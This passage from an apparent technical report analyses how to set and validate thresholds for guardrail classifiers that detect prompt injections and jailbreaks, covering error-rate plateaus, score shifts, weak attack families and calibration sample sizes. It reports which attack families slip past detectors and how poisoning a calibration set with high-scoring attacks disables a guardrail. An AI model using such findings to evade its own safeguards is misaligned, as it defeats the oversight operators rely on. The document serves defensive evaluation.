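| 4 | 1% | 10% | 2.33 | 2.72 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2% | 10% | 2.05 | 2.72 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1% | 20% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 10% | 3.09 | 2.72 | None |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 2.33 | 1.72 | None |

In the last row, the operator has to give up one of the limits. A threshold of 2.33 lets 25% of attacks pass, and a threshold of 1.72 blocks 4.3% of harmless inputs. The AUROC in that row is still 0.983. With these standard deviations and limits of 1% and 10%, the plateau's width is the distance between the two means minus 3.61. A plateau therefore exists only if the means are at least 3.61 apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.995.

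The fourth row uses the benign block rate of 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for. With this limit, the classifier from the first row no longer has a plateau, and the lowest threshold that meets the limit lets 18% of attacks pass. A plateau width therefore means little unless the limits are stated with it.

### How much change a threshold survives

Suppose that after the operator sets T, harmless scores may rise by up to a and attack scores may fall by up to b. Only these two shifts can raise the error rates, since lower harmless scores and higher attack scores can only reduce them.

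In the worst case for the benign block rate, every harmless score rises by a. The harmless inputs that now score at least T are those that previously scored at least T − a, so the new benign block rate is B(T − a). This meets the limit if T − a is at least L, so T must be at least L + a.

The worst case for the attack success rate is that every attack score falls by b. An attack then passes if its old score was below T + b, so the new rate is A(T + b). This meets the limit if T + b is at most U, which means that T must be at most U − b. A threshold therefore survives every permitted change exactly when

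L + a ≤ T ≤ U − b.

Such a threshold exists only if L + a is no greater than U − b, or

W ≥ a + b.

The argument doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed or all inputs to move by the same amount. If the scores of some harmless inputs rise by less than a, the guardrail blocks no more harmless inputs than in the worst case.

In the running example, suppose harmless scores may rise by 0.2 and attack scores may fall by 0.1. Thresholds from 2.53 to 2.62 would still meet both limits after these changes. The table compares three thresholds that all meet both limits before the changes.

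| T | Benign block rate before | Benign block rate after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 0.82% | 1.39% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 2.55 | 0.54% | 0.94% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| 2.70 | 0.35% | 0.62% | 9.7% | 11.5% |

Only 2.55 still meets both limits. If attack scores could fall by 0.2 instead of 0.1, a + b would be 0.40, slightly more than the width of 0.39, and no threshold would be safe against both changes. Where to set T within the remaining range depends on how likely each change is and how much harm it would do.

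The quantities a and b should describe how far the scores near the edges move, because those scores can move while the average stays the same. Suppose the harmless scores keep their mean of 0 but their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2. L then rises from 2.33 to 2.79, which is above U, so the plateau disappears. In the survival condition, a is 0.47.

A change can also move all scores together. If every score rises by c, the plateau moves up by c and keeps its width, and AUROC stays the same. An operator can restore the old error rates by raising T by c, but a frozen threshold may lie outside the plateau. If the common shift can be up to c in either direction, a frozen threshold has to lie between L + c and U − c to stay on the plateau, so the plateau must be at least 2c wide. In the running example, that allows a shift of at most 0.196.

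This allowance is small compared with some real changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports a model update that raised the benign block rate at a frozen threshold from 1.01% to 15.12%. If benign scores were normally distributed and their spread stayed the same, their mean would have to rise by about 1.3 standard deviations to cause that increase.

### Why width depends on the scale

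Stretching or squeezing a classifier's scores changes the width of the plateau but none of the classifier's decisions, as long as the scores keep their order and the threshold is converted with them. The next table shows the running example on its original scale, x, and after two conversions with σ, the sigmoid function that linear probes use. The second conversion subtracts 2.5 from the score and multiplies the result by 3 before applying σ.

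| Scale | L | U | W | Standard deviation of harmless scores | W in those standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.33 | 2.72 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| σ(x) | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.027 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| σ(3(x − 2.5)) | 0.373 | 0.658 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 4.1 |

The three rows describe the same guardrail, which blocks the same inputs at matching thresholds and has the same error rates at both edges of the plateau. A vendor could still make the plateau look ten times as wide by reporting the third row instead of the second.

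A plateau's width is informative only when compared with a shift measured on the same scale. If harmless scores rise by 0.1 on the original scale, L moves by 0.1 in the first row, 0.008 in the second and 0.072 in the third. Each move narrows the plateau by 25% to 29%, so an operator reaches much the same conclusion on every scale.

Dividing the plateau's width by the standard deviation of the harmless scores removes the effect of doubling every score, because the width and the standard deviation both double and their ratio stays the same. Applying the sigmoid still changes the ratio, as the last column shows, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Reporting that a plateau is 0.39 standard deviations of the harmless scores wide is therefore useful only if the report also names the scale and gives a shift in the same units for comparison.

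A shift that is uniform on one scale is usually uneven on another. The rise of 0.1 on the original scale moves a harmless score near L by 0.008 after the first conversion, but a score at the harmless mean by 0.025. An operator who measured the average shift on the converted scale would therefore overestimate how far L had moved. Computing L separately from the old and new scores and then subtracting is safer. When scores cluster near 0 or 1, working with the logits also helps because it spreads the scores out again.

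### A default at the edge of the zero-leakage range

*VLMSHIELD* (Qi, Tang et al., 2026) describes a guardrail for vision-language models. The guardrail extracts features from the text and the image with CLIP, a model that represents both in a common form. A small neural network then turns the features into probabilities that the prompt is harmless or malicious. In tests of five thresholds, higher ones blocked more prompts, which suggests that the threshold is the minimum probability of being harmless that a prompt needs to pass. Subtracting it from 1 gives T in the convention used here.

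| Published threshold | T | Benign block rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.16% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 9.54% | 0.00% |
| 0.5 (default) | 0.5 | 3.67% | 0.00% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.66% | 5.27% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.00% | 10.04% |

Qi and colleagues call the default the best balance because it blocks the fewest harmless prompts among the settings that let no attacks through. For the same reason, it sits at the measured edge of the zero-leakage range. The true edge lies somewhere between T = 0.5 and T = 0.6, and five thresholds are too few to show how far the default is from it.

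The table can also be used to estimate how a shift in scores would affect the error rates. If every attack score fell by 0.1, the attack success rate at T = 0.5 would be 5.27%, the rate now measured at T = 0.6. If every harmless score rose by 0.1, the benign block rate at T = 0.5 would be 9.54%, the rate now measured at T = 0.4.

With limits of 1% on the benign block rate and 10% on the attack success rate, T = 0.6 is the only measured threshold that meets both. The attack success rate is flat from 0.3 to 0.5, but all three thresholds measured there block too many harmless prompts. L must lie between 0.5 and 0.6 and U between 0.6 and 0.7, so the plateau is less than 0.2 wide. Linear interpolation gives a width of about 0.11, but the true curves may not be straight between the measured points. A shift of 0.1 in either group's scores could make even T = 0.6 fail. If attack scores fell by that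 much, the attack success rate would rise to 10.04%, just over the limit. If harmless scores rose by that much, the benign block rate would rise to 3.67%.

The zero leakage rate is uncertain. In their main results, Qi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.71% on the same attack collection, MM-SafetyBench, at the default threshold of T = 0.5. That would be 12 prompts if they used the same 1,680 as elsewhere in the paper. The sweep may have used a different sample, since neither 5.27% nor 10.04% corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 1,680. Other attacks also leaked at the default threshold, including 2.13% of those made with HADES, which hides harmful intent in altered images. For those attacks, the zero-leakage range must end below T = 0.5.

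### A sharp drop for one kind of attack

The sweep of Reflex-Guard by Ahmed and colleagues has a much steeper edge. They tested 60 DrAttack prompts, the kind that needed a threshold of 0.03 instead of the default 0.25. Their reported detection percentages correspond to the following counts.

| T | DrAttack prompts caught | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 60 | 0% |
| 0.04 | 45 | 25% |
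| 0.05 | 35 | 42% |
| 0.06 | 20 | 67% |
| 0.07 and above | 0 | 100% |

Detection falls from complete to zero within a threshold range of 0.04. Above 0.07, the attack success rate stays at 100%. An operator who tested only small changes around the default of 0.25 would see no change in detection of these prompts and would find the setting stable.

The other edge, L, comes from the harmless scores in the same paper. Ahmed and colleagues report that 1% of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.0087, so L is about 0.009 for a 1% limit. The highest harmless score was 0.027. A 10% attack limit allows 6 of the 60 DrAttack prompts to pass. None pass at a threshold of 0.03 and 15 pass at 0.04, so U lies between those thresholds and the plateau is between 0.021 and 0.031 wide.

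The plateau looks extremely narrow because the scores are probabilities squeezed towards zero. On the logit scale, it is between 1.3 and 1.6 wide. The median harmless score (0.0003) is 3.4 away from L on that scale, so the plateau is 37% to 46% as wide as that gap. The corresponding figure in the running example is 17%. By this measure, Reflex-Guard has more room than the running example, even though its plateau is less than a tenth as wide in raw scores.

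The scale also affects how much DrAttack seems to narrow the plateau. Base64 attacks, the other kind with fairly low scores, had a mean score of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If their scores were roughly normally distributed, U for Base64 alone would be about 0.57. Including DrAttack would then make the plateau about 20 times narrower in probabilities but only three or four times narrower in logits.

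These calculations depend on figures that are inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues write that most DrAttack scores lay between 0.019 and 0.023. A threshold of 0.03 would then miss most of the prompts, but their table shows that it catches all 60. The counts in the table imply a mean score between about 0.047 and 0.057, which fits the reported mean of 0.05, and they also allow the reported standard deviation of 0.008. The range of 0.019 to 0.023 is therefore probably wrong. If it were right and the table wrong, U would be about 0.02, and the recommended threshold would lie outside the plateau.

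A second conflict is more serious because it concerns the harmless prompts. For the same classifier, Ahmed and colleagues report a precision of 95.2% and a detection rate of 95.9% at the default threshold of 0.25. On a roughly balanced test set, this means the guardrail blocked about 5% or 6% of harmless prompts. But if no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, the guardrail should have blocked none. If the precision is right, L is above 0.25, while U for DrAttack is below 0.07 in the table, so no single threshold would meet both limits.

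Their deployment advice also fits poorly with the low harmless scores. They suggest using 0.03 only when a prompt shows signs of DrAttack, such as a claim to be doing research, and 0.25 otherwise. A threshold of 0.03 catches every attack that 0.25 catches. If it blocks none of the 2,000 harmless prompts, as they report, the operator could use it for every prompt. A second threshold helps only if 0.03 causes false alarms, as the precision figure implies it does.

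They also describe general detection at 0.03 as 0.4 percentage points below the default result, which is impossible on the same scores because lowering the threshold cannot reduce detection. Their table has the expected order, with 98.7% at 0.03 and 95.9% at 0.25. Checking the stored scores of the harmless and DrAttack prompts would show whether the plateau exists.

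## When does a wide plateau mislead?

A plateau describes one guardrail on one test set. An operator can measure the plateau's width correctly and still misjudge how the guardrail will behave in use, because the plot showed the wrong quantity or the test set lacked the inputs that cause problems.

### A stable rate at a bad level

Some guardrails score almost every input near 0 or 1, so the error rates look reassuringly steady as T moves through the middle of the scale. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a guardrail that reasons in writing before giving a verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Nearly every threshold therefore has the same effect, which leaves an operator almost no room to lower the benign block rate by adjusting T. When that rate had to stay at 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

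Biswas shows how bad a stable level can be. He froze the thresholds of the three released detectors at the values that blocked 1% of harmless prompts, then tested the detectors on several kinds of attack. The table gives the attack success rates. The last two rows use attacks from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and other material.

| Attacks (number) | ProtectAI v2, T = 0.028 | Prompt Guard 2 (larger), T = 0.004 | Prompt Guard 2 (smaller), T = 0.021 |
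|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (263) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks (396) | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents (60) | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Output hijacking in documents (150) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The hijacking attacks tell the model, for example, to encode its answer or reply in another language. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the 150 attacks a mean score of about 0.003, so at most 10 of them can have scored 0.05 or more. The attack success rate therefore stays between 93% and 100% at every threshold from 0.05 to 1. This plateau is very wide, but it is useless because almost every attack gets through.

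Biswas also measured how confidently the detectors missed attacks. His severity score is the mean of 1 − s over the missed attacks, where s is the risk score. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with at least ten misses, while the miss rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. Severity is high partly because a missed attack must score below the threshold T, which puts severity above 1 − T, or above 0.996 when T is 0.004. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds, by a factor of two to thirty. But on the logit scale, a score of 0.002 is only 0.7 below a threshold of 0.004, so high severity alone doesn't prove that T would have to move far to catch the missed attacks.

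Lowering T recovers little because many harmless documents score in the same range as the attacks. At the frozen thresholds, all three detectors already blocked more than 1% of the harmless documents. Biswas reset T to block 1% of them, and in each case he had to raise it:

| Detector and attacks | Harmless documents blocked, frozen T | Attacks passed, frozen T | Reset T | Attacks passed, reset T |
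|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, scams and misinformation | 39.7% | 65.0% | 1.000 | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI v2, hijacking | 39.7% | 69.3% | 1.000 | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger), scams and misinformation | 14.5% | 21.7% | 0.013 | 68.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger), hijacking | 14.5% | 69.3% | 0.013 | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller), hijacking | 2.7% | 96.7% | 0.059 | 100% |

A severity of 1.00 can accompany either poor ranking or a badly placed threshold. ProtectAI v2 has this severity and an AUROC of 0.42 on the hijacking attacks, so it ranks a typical attack below a typical harmless document, which no threshold can fix. The language model that Biswas used as a judge had the same severity, but it ranked attacks well and its threshold T could still be lowered.

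The operator can tell them apart by resetting T, as Biswas did. This means setting T to the lowest value that keeps false positives on harmless inputs of the new kind within the benign limit, then counting the attacks that still pass. If more pass than the attack limit allows, U is below L, and the guardrail has no plateau for those limits, even if its curves are flat.

### Harmless prompts that are too easy

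The highest-scoring harmless inputs determine L. If the test set leaves out the harmless inputs that the guardrail would score high, L comes out too low and the plateau looks too wide.

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to expose this problem. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts, about half of them attacks. One is a logistic regression on word frequencies, and the other two are fine-tuned language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They put all paraphrases of a source prompt in the same split, so the ordinary test set of 3,918 prompts contains no reworded training examples. Separate stress sets cover hard-benign prompts, disguised attacks, new subject areas and new formats.

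Shire and Kim took 872 of the 1,472 hard-benign prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing them by topic and not by whether a detector flagged them. The other 600 were written for the benchmark. Two annotators independently labelled a sample of 200 prompts as harmless or not and agreed on 199.

On the ordinary test set, DeBERTa-v3 had an F1 score of 0.988 at T = 0.5 and blocked 1.2% of harmless prompts. At the same threshold, it blocked 31% of the public hard-benign prompts and 48% of the written ones.

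To test whether a better threshold would help, Shire and Kim trained each detector with five random seeds and swept T from 0 to 1 for each seed. They looked for an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and a block rate of at most 10% on the public hard-benign prompts. No threshold met both conditions for any detector or seed. The table shows the lowest block rates achieved with an F1 of at least 0.95.

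| Detector | Mean lowest block rate | Range across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 22.6% | 15.0% to 31.1% |
| DistilBERT | 27.7% | 12.3% to 38.8% |
| Word frequencies | 24.1% | Same in every run |

For example, one DeBERTa-v3 model gave 62.8% of the hard-benign prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more. Raising T from just above 0.1 to 0.9 therefore cuts their block rate only from 37% to 32%.

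A figure elsewhere in the paper conflicts with the sweep. Shire and Kim write that DeBERTa-v3 could detect 92.2% of attacks while blocking 10% of the full hard-benign set. Since it also blocks very few ordinary harmless prompts, that operating point would have an F1 of about 0.955. Yet they say no threshold meets the two conditions on the full set either. Rerunning the sweep on the stored scores would resolve the conflict. The table's minimums cover only the 872 public prompts, so the conflict doesn't directly affect them.

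DeBERTa-v3's precision drops from 0.893 to 0.070 as attacks fall from one input in ten to a more realistic one in a thousand. Even the lower figure assumes a benign block rate of only about 1.3%, close to the rate on the ordinary test set. If 5% of harmless traffic resembled the public hard-benign prompts, of which DeBERTa-v3 blocks 33% at its tuned thresholds, the overall benign block rate would rise to about 2.9%, and precision at one attack in a thousand would fall to about 0.03. The 5% is an illustration, and Shire and Kim warn that their stress sets measure sensitivity and do not predict false-alarm rates in deployment.

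Adding difficult prompts to the test set is not enough if they resemble the training data. Shire and Kim retrained DeBERTa-v3 with 419 extra harmless prompts that contained security-related language. Its block rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written hard-benign prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. An operator who tested the retrained detector only on the written prompts would conclude that the problem was solved.

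A detector's false-alarm rate depends on the form of the text as well as its topic. Liu found that, at the same threshold, ProtectAI v2 blocked 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents, it blocked 66.9% of harmless tool outputs. Across 15 detectors, the false-alarm ranking on one agent benchmark largely predicted the ranking on the other, but false alarms on ordinary text did not predict either.

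A better test is to run a separate sweep for each source of harmless inputs and take the highest L. The sources should include the application's own inputs and difficult prompts that the detector's developers didn't use or imitate in training. Prompts with explicit instructions, such as taking on a role or running a script, deserve particular attention because in PIDS-Bench, DeBERTa-v3 blocked 59% of the public hard-benign prompts that contained them and 25% of the rest.

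### When the best threshold is arbitrary

A common way to choose T is to take the value with the highest F1 on a validation set, a labelled set kept separate from the training and test data. Shire and Kim did this on 3,989 prompts, trying thresholds 0.002 apart. For the five DeBERTa-v3 models, the best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. For DistilBERT, they ranged from 0.112 to 0.664. The word-frequency detector's best threshold was 0.518 every time because its training produced the same model in every run, so the repeated value isn't evidence of a well-defined best threshold.

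Shire and Kim note that the operating points were close together despite the scattered thresholds, because F1 is nearly flat across the high-scoring range. The flatness plausibly caused the scatter too, though they don't say so. The validation set contains about 2,030 attacks, so one more error lowers F1 by only about 0.00025. If few inputs score in the middle of the scale, thresholds far apart differ by only a handful of errors, and chance can determine which one has the highest F1.

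The scatter could also reflect real differences in the best threshold, since each seed produces a separate model and the models may place their scores differently. Shire and Kim's calibration results offer some evidence against large differences in scale. To calibrate the five models, they had to divide the logits by a factor that averaged 2.02, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. But this factor measures how stretched the scores are, and a shift of all the scores up or down could still move the best threshold.

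Resampling the validation prompts while keeping one trained model fixed would separate the two explanations. If the best threshold still varied, differences between models could not be the cause. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) used this kind of resampling for credit-risk forecasts. The F1-best thresholds varied widely, and many exceeded 0.70, although the underlying distribution of forecasts was the same. Sampling alone can therefore scatter the best threshold, but the same test on the DeBERTa-v3 models would be more convincing because credit forecasts are not guardrail scores.

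*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Picking the highest F1 on a sample favours thresholds that were lucky on that sample, an effect known as the winner's curse. The paper considers a classifier whose scores carry no information. The best policy for F1 is then to flag everything, yet a threshold that flags only the top-scoring input has a constant chance of looking better on the sample. This chance doesn't shrink as the sample grows, up to a size of

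(1 − b) / b²,

where b is the share of positives. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the limit is 999,000 inputs. If half are attacks, it is only 2, so this particular result can't explain the scatter in PIDS-Bench.

Thresholds with similar F1 scores can also differ greatly in how many benign prompts they block. At their F1-best thresholds, the DeBERTa-v3 models blocked 32.8% of the public hard-benign prompts on average. Among thresholds with an F1 of at least 0.95, the lowest rate was 22.6%, so lowering F1 by less than 0.04 would remove almost a third of those false alarms.

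The F1-best threshold also depends on how common attacks are in the validation set. In the running example, it is 1.99 if half the inputs are attacks and 3.58 if one in a thousand is. The scores and both error rates at any given T are the same in the two cases. Neither threshold is on the plateau, which runs from 2.33 to 2.72. A threshold of 1.99 blocks 2.3% of harmless inputs, and 3.58 lets 34% of attacks pass. In the credit-risk study, the F1-best threshold also rose, from 0.16 to 0.71, as the events became rarer.

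An operator can avoid this problem by finding L and U from the two limits instead of maximising F1. If only F1 is available, the operator can list every threshold whose F1 is within a few errors of the maximum. If the list covers most of the scale, the reported optimum is close to arbitrary, and the operator needs another criterion to choose a threshold. Even L and U can mislead on a small test set, where a chance gap between neighbouring scores may look like part of a plateau.

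### Weak families inside a good average

The pooled attack success rate is a weighted average over attack families. If family k makes up a share w_k of the test attacks and passes at rate A_k, then

A(T) = Σ w_k · A_k(T).

The guardrail can therefore let through nearly all attacks from a family that makes up a small share of the total, while the pooled rate stays within its limit. Suppose 10% of the attacks in the running example belong to a family whose scores have a mean of 2 instead of 4, with the same standard deviation of 1. At T = 2.5, the guardrail lets through 13% of all attacks but 69% of that family.

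With a limit of 10%, the pooled rate at least gives a warning, but not if the family makes up only 5% of attacks. The pooled rate at a threshold of 2.5 is then 9.8%, and the guardrail has a plateau from 2.33 to 2.51. At every threshold on that plateau, 63% to 70% of the weaker family gets through. If the family later grew to 10% of attacks, the pooled rate would rise above the limit without any change in the scores.

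Reflex-Guard, a guardrail built by Ahmed and colleagues, comes close to this situation. Between thresholds of 0.07 and 0.25, its detection rate on general attacks falls only from 96.5% to 95.9%, but it misses all 60 DrAttack prompts throughout that range. If the general rates come from the 2,568 attacks in the main test set, adding the 60 prompts gives a pooled attack success rate of about 6% across the range, which meets a 10% limit. Sixty prompts from one family is a small sample, but missing all of them is hard to dismiss as chance.

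How an operator groups the attacks also matters. Shire and Kim sorted attacks from their main data into six strategies, such as role-play and encoding, and DistilBERT detected at least 96% of the attacks in each. They also wrote new attacks in the vocabulary of four subject areas. At T = 0.5, DistilBERT detected over 99% of the medical, legal and financial attacks but only 43.5% of the code attacks. With 250 attacks in each area, the pooled attack success rate is 14%, compared with 56.5% for code. Sorting the original attacks by strategy would not have revealed this weakness.

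Different detectors can be weak on different attack families. Liu divided BIPIA's injections by the attacker's goal and set T for each detector to block 1% of BIPIA's harmless inputs. Sheltron, a detector built for agents, caught 57% of the injections overall, including 87% of those that changed how the model answered the user's own question but only 16% of active code attacks. A general-purpose language model used as a judge caught 1% of the answer-changing injections and 61% of active code attacks. Liu's prompt for the judge asked about unwanted actions, which may explain part of the difference.

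To check for weak families, an operator calculates U separately for each family and uses the lowest value. In the running example, the weaker family's U is 0.72, far below L at 2.33. Lowering T to 0.72 would block 24% of harmless inputs, so the operator has to improve the scores or defend against that family in some other way. Even a separate sweep for every known family uses fixed attacks, so it does not measure how the guardrail would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

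Pooling harmless inputs causes the same problem at the lower edge. At their default settings, Llama Guard 3-1B blocked slightly fewer of Shire and Kim's hard-benign prompts overall than ProtectAI v2. But it blocked more of the prompts from public collections (23.7% against 8.3%) and fewer of the written prompts (9.7% against 41.0%). Which classifier would disturb users less depends on whether their requests are more like the public prompts or the written ones.

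## How many test prompts does it take to locate a threshold?

A threshold set for a benign block rate of 1% depends on very few scores. With 1,000 harmless prompts in the calibration set, the operator sets the threshold, T, at the tenth-highest score. The 990 lower scores could change without moving T, as long as they stayed below it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, planting ten high-scoring attacks in a calibration set of 1,000 pushed T above the score of every harmless prompt, and the guardrail then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

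Sampling variation can put T in the wrong place even without an attacker. A second sample of 1,000 prompts from the same traffic would have a different tenth-highest score, so setting T from it would give a different block rate in use.

### How far the true rate can be from 1%

For any harmless input, let u be the share of all harmless traffic that scores at least as high. If scores never tie, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The input with the k-th highest of n scores has the k-th smallest u, and if T equals that score, this u is the true benign block rate. The k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers has a known distribution, so

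B(T) ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The true rate has a mean of k/(n + 1), regardless of how the classifier's scores are distributed. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, it lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of draws. With n = 5,000 and k = 50, the range is about 0.7% to 1.3%. The relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

*Operating-Point Failure* redrew the calibration set 1,000 times and reset T each time, which allows a rough check of the Beta distribution. Because k is five times larger with a 5% target than with a 1% target, the distribution predicts that the error will vary about 44% as much. The measured error, before any model update, varied 36% to 45% as much.

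The same distribution appears in conformal prediction, which also sets cutoffs by ranking calibration scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for an error rate of 10%, where the standard deviation of the true rate is about a tenth of the target. At an error rate of 1%, the standard deviation is almost a third of the target, and matching the relative precision of the 10% case would take about 11,000 prompts.

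The measured rate varies both because T varies and because the test set is finite, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. If T comes from 1,000 prompts and the test set has 500, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the true rate. Tehabsim and colleagues allowed for this variation when they set thresholds for a 5% rate on only 200 prompts. They calculated that chance alone could plausibly produce a measured rate of up to about 9%.

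### The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm

Setting T at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores gives a rate of about 1% on average, but the true rate exceeds 1% in 46% of draws. Tong, Feng and Li chose thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets with a 5% limit, and only about half of the thresholds met the limit (*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, 2016). Five-fold cross-validation did no better.

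Their remedy, the umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that produces scores. The operator chooses a limit α and a tolerated probability δ of exceeding it. T falls too low exactly when fewer than k of the n calibration prompts come from the highest-scoring share α of harmless traffic. The probability of this is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) · α^j · (1 − α)^(n − j), summed from j = 0 to k − 1.

(Tong and colleagues count ranks from the bottom, which gives an equivalent formula.) The algorithm then has three steps:

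1. Score n harmless prompts that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Find the largest k for which v(k) is at most δ.
3. Block only inputs that score strictly above the k-th highest score.

With α = 1%, δ = 5% and n = 1,000, v(5) is 2.9% and v(6) is 6.6%, so k is 5. Four harmless calibration scores lie above the cutoff, instead of about ten. "Strictly above" matters when scores tie, because blocking at the fifth-highest score could also block many inputs that share it. If a system blocks at or above T, the operator therefore sets T just above that score.

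If the sample is too small, even k = 1, which puts the threshold just above every harmless score in the sample, can't ensure with 95% confidence that the false positive rate stays within the limit. The threshold can flag more than 1% of harmless prompts if all n sampled prompts miss the top 1% of scores, which happens with probability 0.99^n. Keeping that probability to at most 5% takes at least 299 prompts. A 0.1% limit, the rate Cunningham and colleagues aimed for, takes at least 2,995. With the roughly 28 harmless questions in Maiorano's calibration set, a threshold just above every score would have a 75% chance of exceeding a 1% false positive rate.

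Meeting the minimum guarantees that the benign limit holds, but it guarantees nothing about attacks. The table shows the algorithm applied to the running example, whose plateau extends from 2.33 to 2.72.

| Harmless prompts | Harmless scores allowed above the cutoff | Median T | Attack success rate at that T | Chance that T is on the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 2.83 | 12.1% | 32% |
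| 500 | 1 | 2.71 | 9.9% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.60 | 8.1% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 2.42 | 5.7% | 95% |

With 299 prompts, the algorithm usually sets T so high that too many attacks pass. With more prompts, it can lower T towards L and still keep the guarantee. For comparison, using the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores puts T on the plateau only 54% of the time.

Operators with little data could instead assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, derive a threshold for normally distributed data that requires no minimum sample size. In the running example, estimating L from the mean and standard deviation is as precise as ranking almost four times as many scores. But real scores may have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. In *Operating-Point Failure*, the 99th percentile of harmless scores after a model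 update was higher than a normal distribution implies in eight of nine cases, so a threshold based on the normal formula would be too low.

Wrong labels move T in the opposite direction. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the original algorithm is too conservative when the calibration data contain mislabelled items, and corrects this by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold. If five of the 1,000 "harmless" prompts in the running example were really attacks, the median T would rise from 2.60 to about 3.2, and 21% of attacks would pass. The highest-scoring calibration prompts are therefore worth checking by hand.

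The guarantee also requires the operator to fix k before looking at the scores. An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the best-looking one may choose one that looks good only by chance. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, divides the 5% error probability among all the candidate rules so that every bound holds at once. For a sweep of 11 thresholds, this raises the smallest sample that can support a 1% limit from 299 to 537.

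### Error bars for L, U and W

The plateau's two edges come from different samples, L from harmless prompts and U from attacks. For a large sample, the standard error of L is approximately

√(α(1 − α)/n) / f(L),

where f(L) is the density of harmless scores at L. The formula for U uses the attack limit, the number of attacks and the density of attack scores at U. L is harder to locate because harmless scores are sparse there. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the running example has standard errors of 0.12 for L, 0.05 for U and 0.13 for W. A 95% interval for the width is therefore about 0.14 to 0.65, around a true value of 0.39. With 5,000 of each, it is 0.28 to 0.51.

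For the shifts of 0.2 and 0.1 considered earlier, the survival condition W ≥ a + b requires a width of at least 0.30. The plateau is wide enough, but a typical sample needs about 7,600 prompts of each kind before the interval's lower end exceeds 0.30.

The density f(L) is unknown in practice, so an operator can use the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by redrawing from the existing one:

1. Draw n scores with replacement from the n harmless scores and, separately, as many attack scores as the test set contains.
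2. Recompute L, U and W.
3. Repeat this, for example, 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each quantity.

The operator should also count the redraws in which U falls below L. If there are many, the sample doesn't establish that a plateau exists.

Recomputing the edges in every redraw is essential because redrawing the test prompts with T fixed measures uncertainty about the error rates at that T, not about where T should be.

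The bootstrap is unreliable when L depends on only one or two scores, because it cannot draw a score above the highest one observed. An interval based on the scores' ranks is safer. With 1,000 independent harmless prompts and a 1% limit, the true L lies between the 18th-highest and the 4th-highest score in at least 95% of samples.

To find a threshold that meets both limits, the operator can apply the umbrella algorithm to each class. The harmless scores give a cautious lower edge, and the attack scores, ranked from the bottom, give a cautious upper edge. (A 10% attack limit at 95% confidence needs at least 29 attacks.) Any T between the two edges meets both limits with at least 90% confidence. In the running example, 1,000 prompts of each kind typically leave a range about 0.03 wide, and 5,000 leave one about 0.26 wide. Tong and colleagues combine the two classes similarly in their NP-ROC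 bands, which show a range for one error at each guaranteed limit on the other.

### Near-duplicates carry less information

All these calculations assume independent prompts. Ten rewordings of one request are likely to score alike, so they provide little more information than one prompt. Resampling them separately makes the error bars too narrow. The bootstrap should instead draw all rewordings of a request together as a group.

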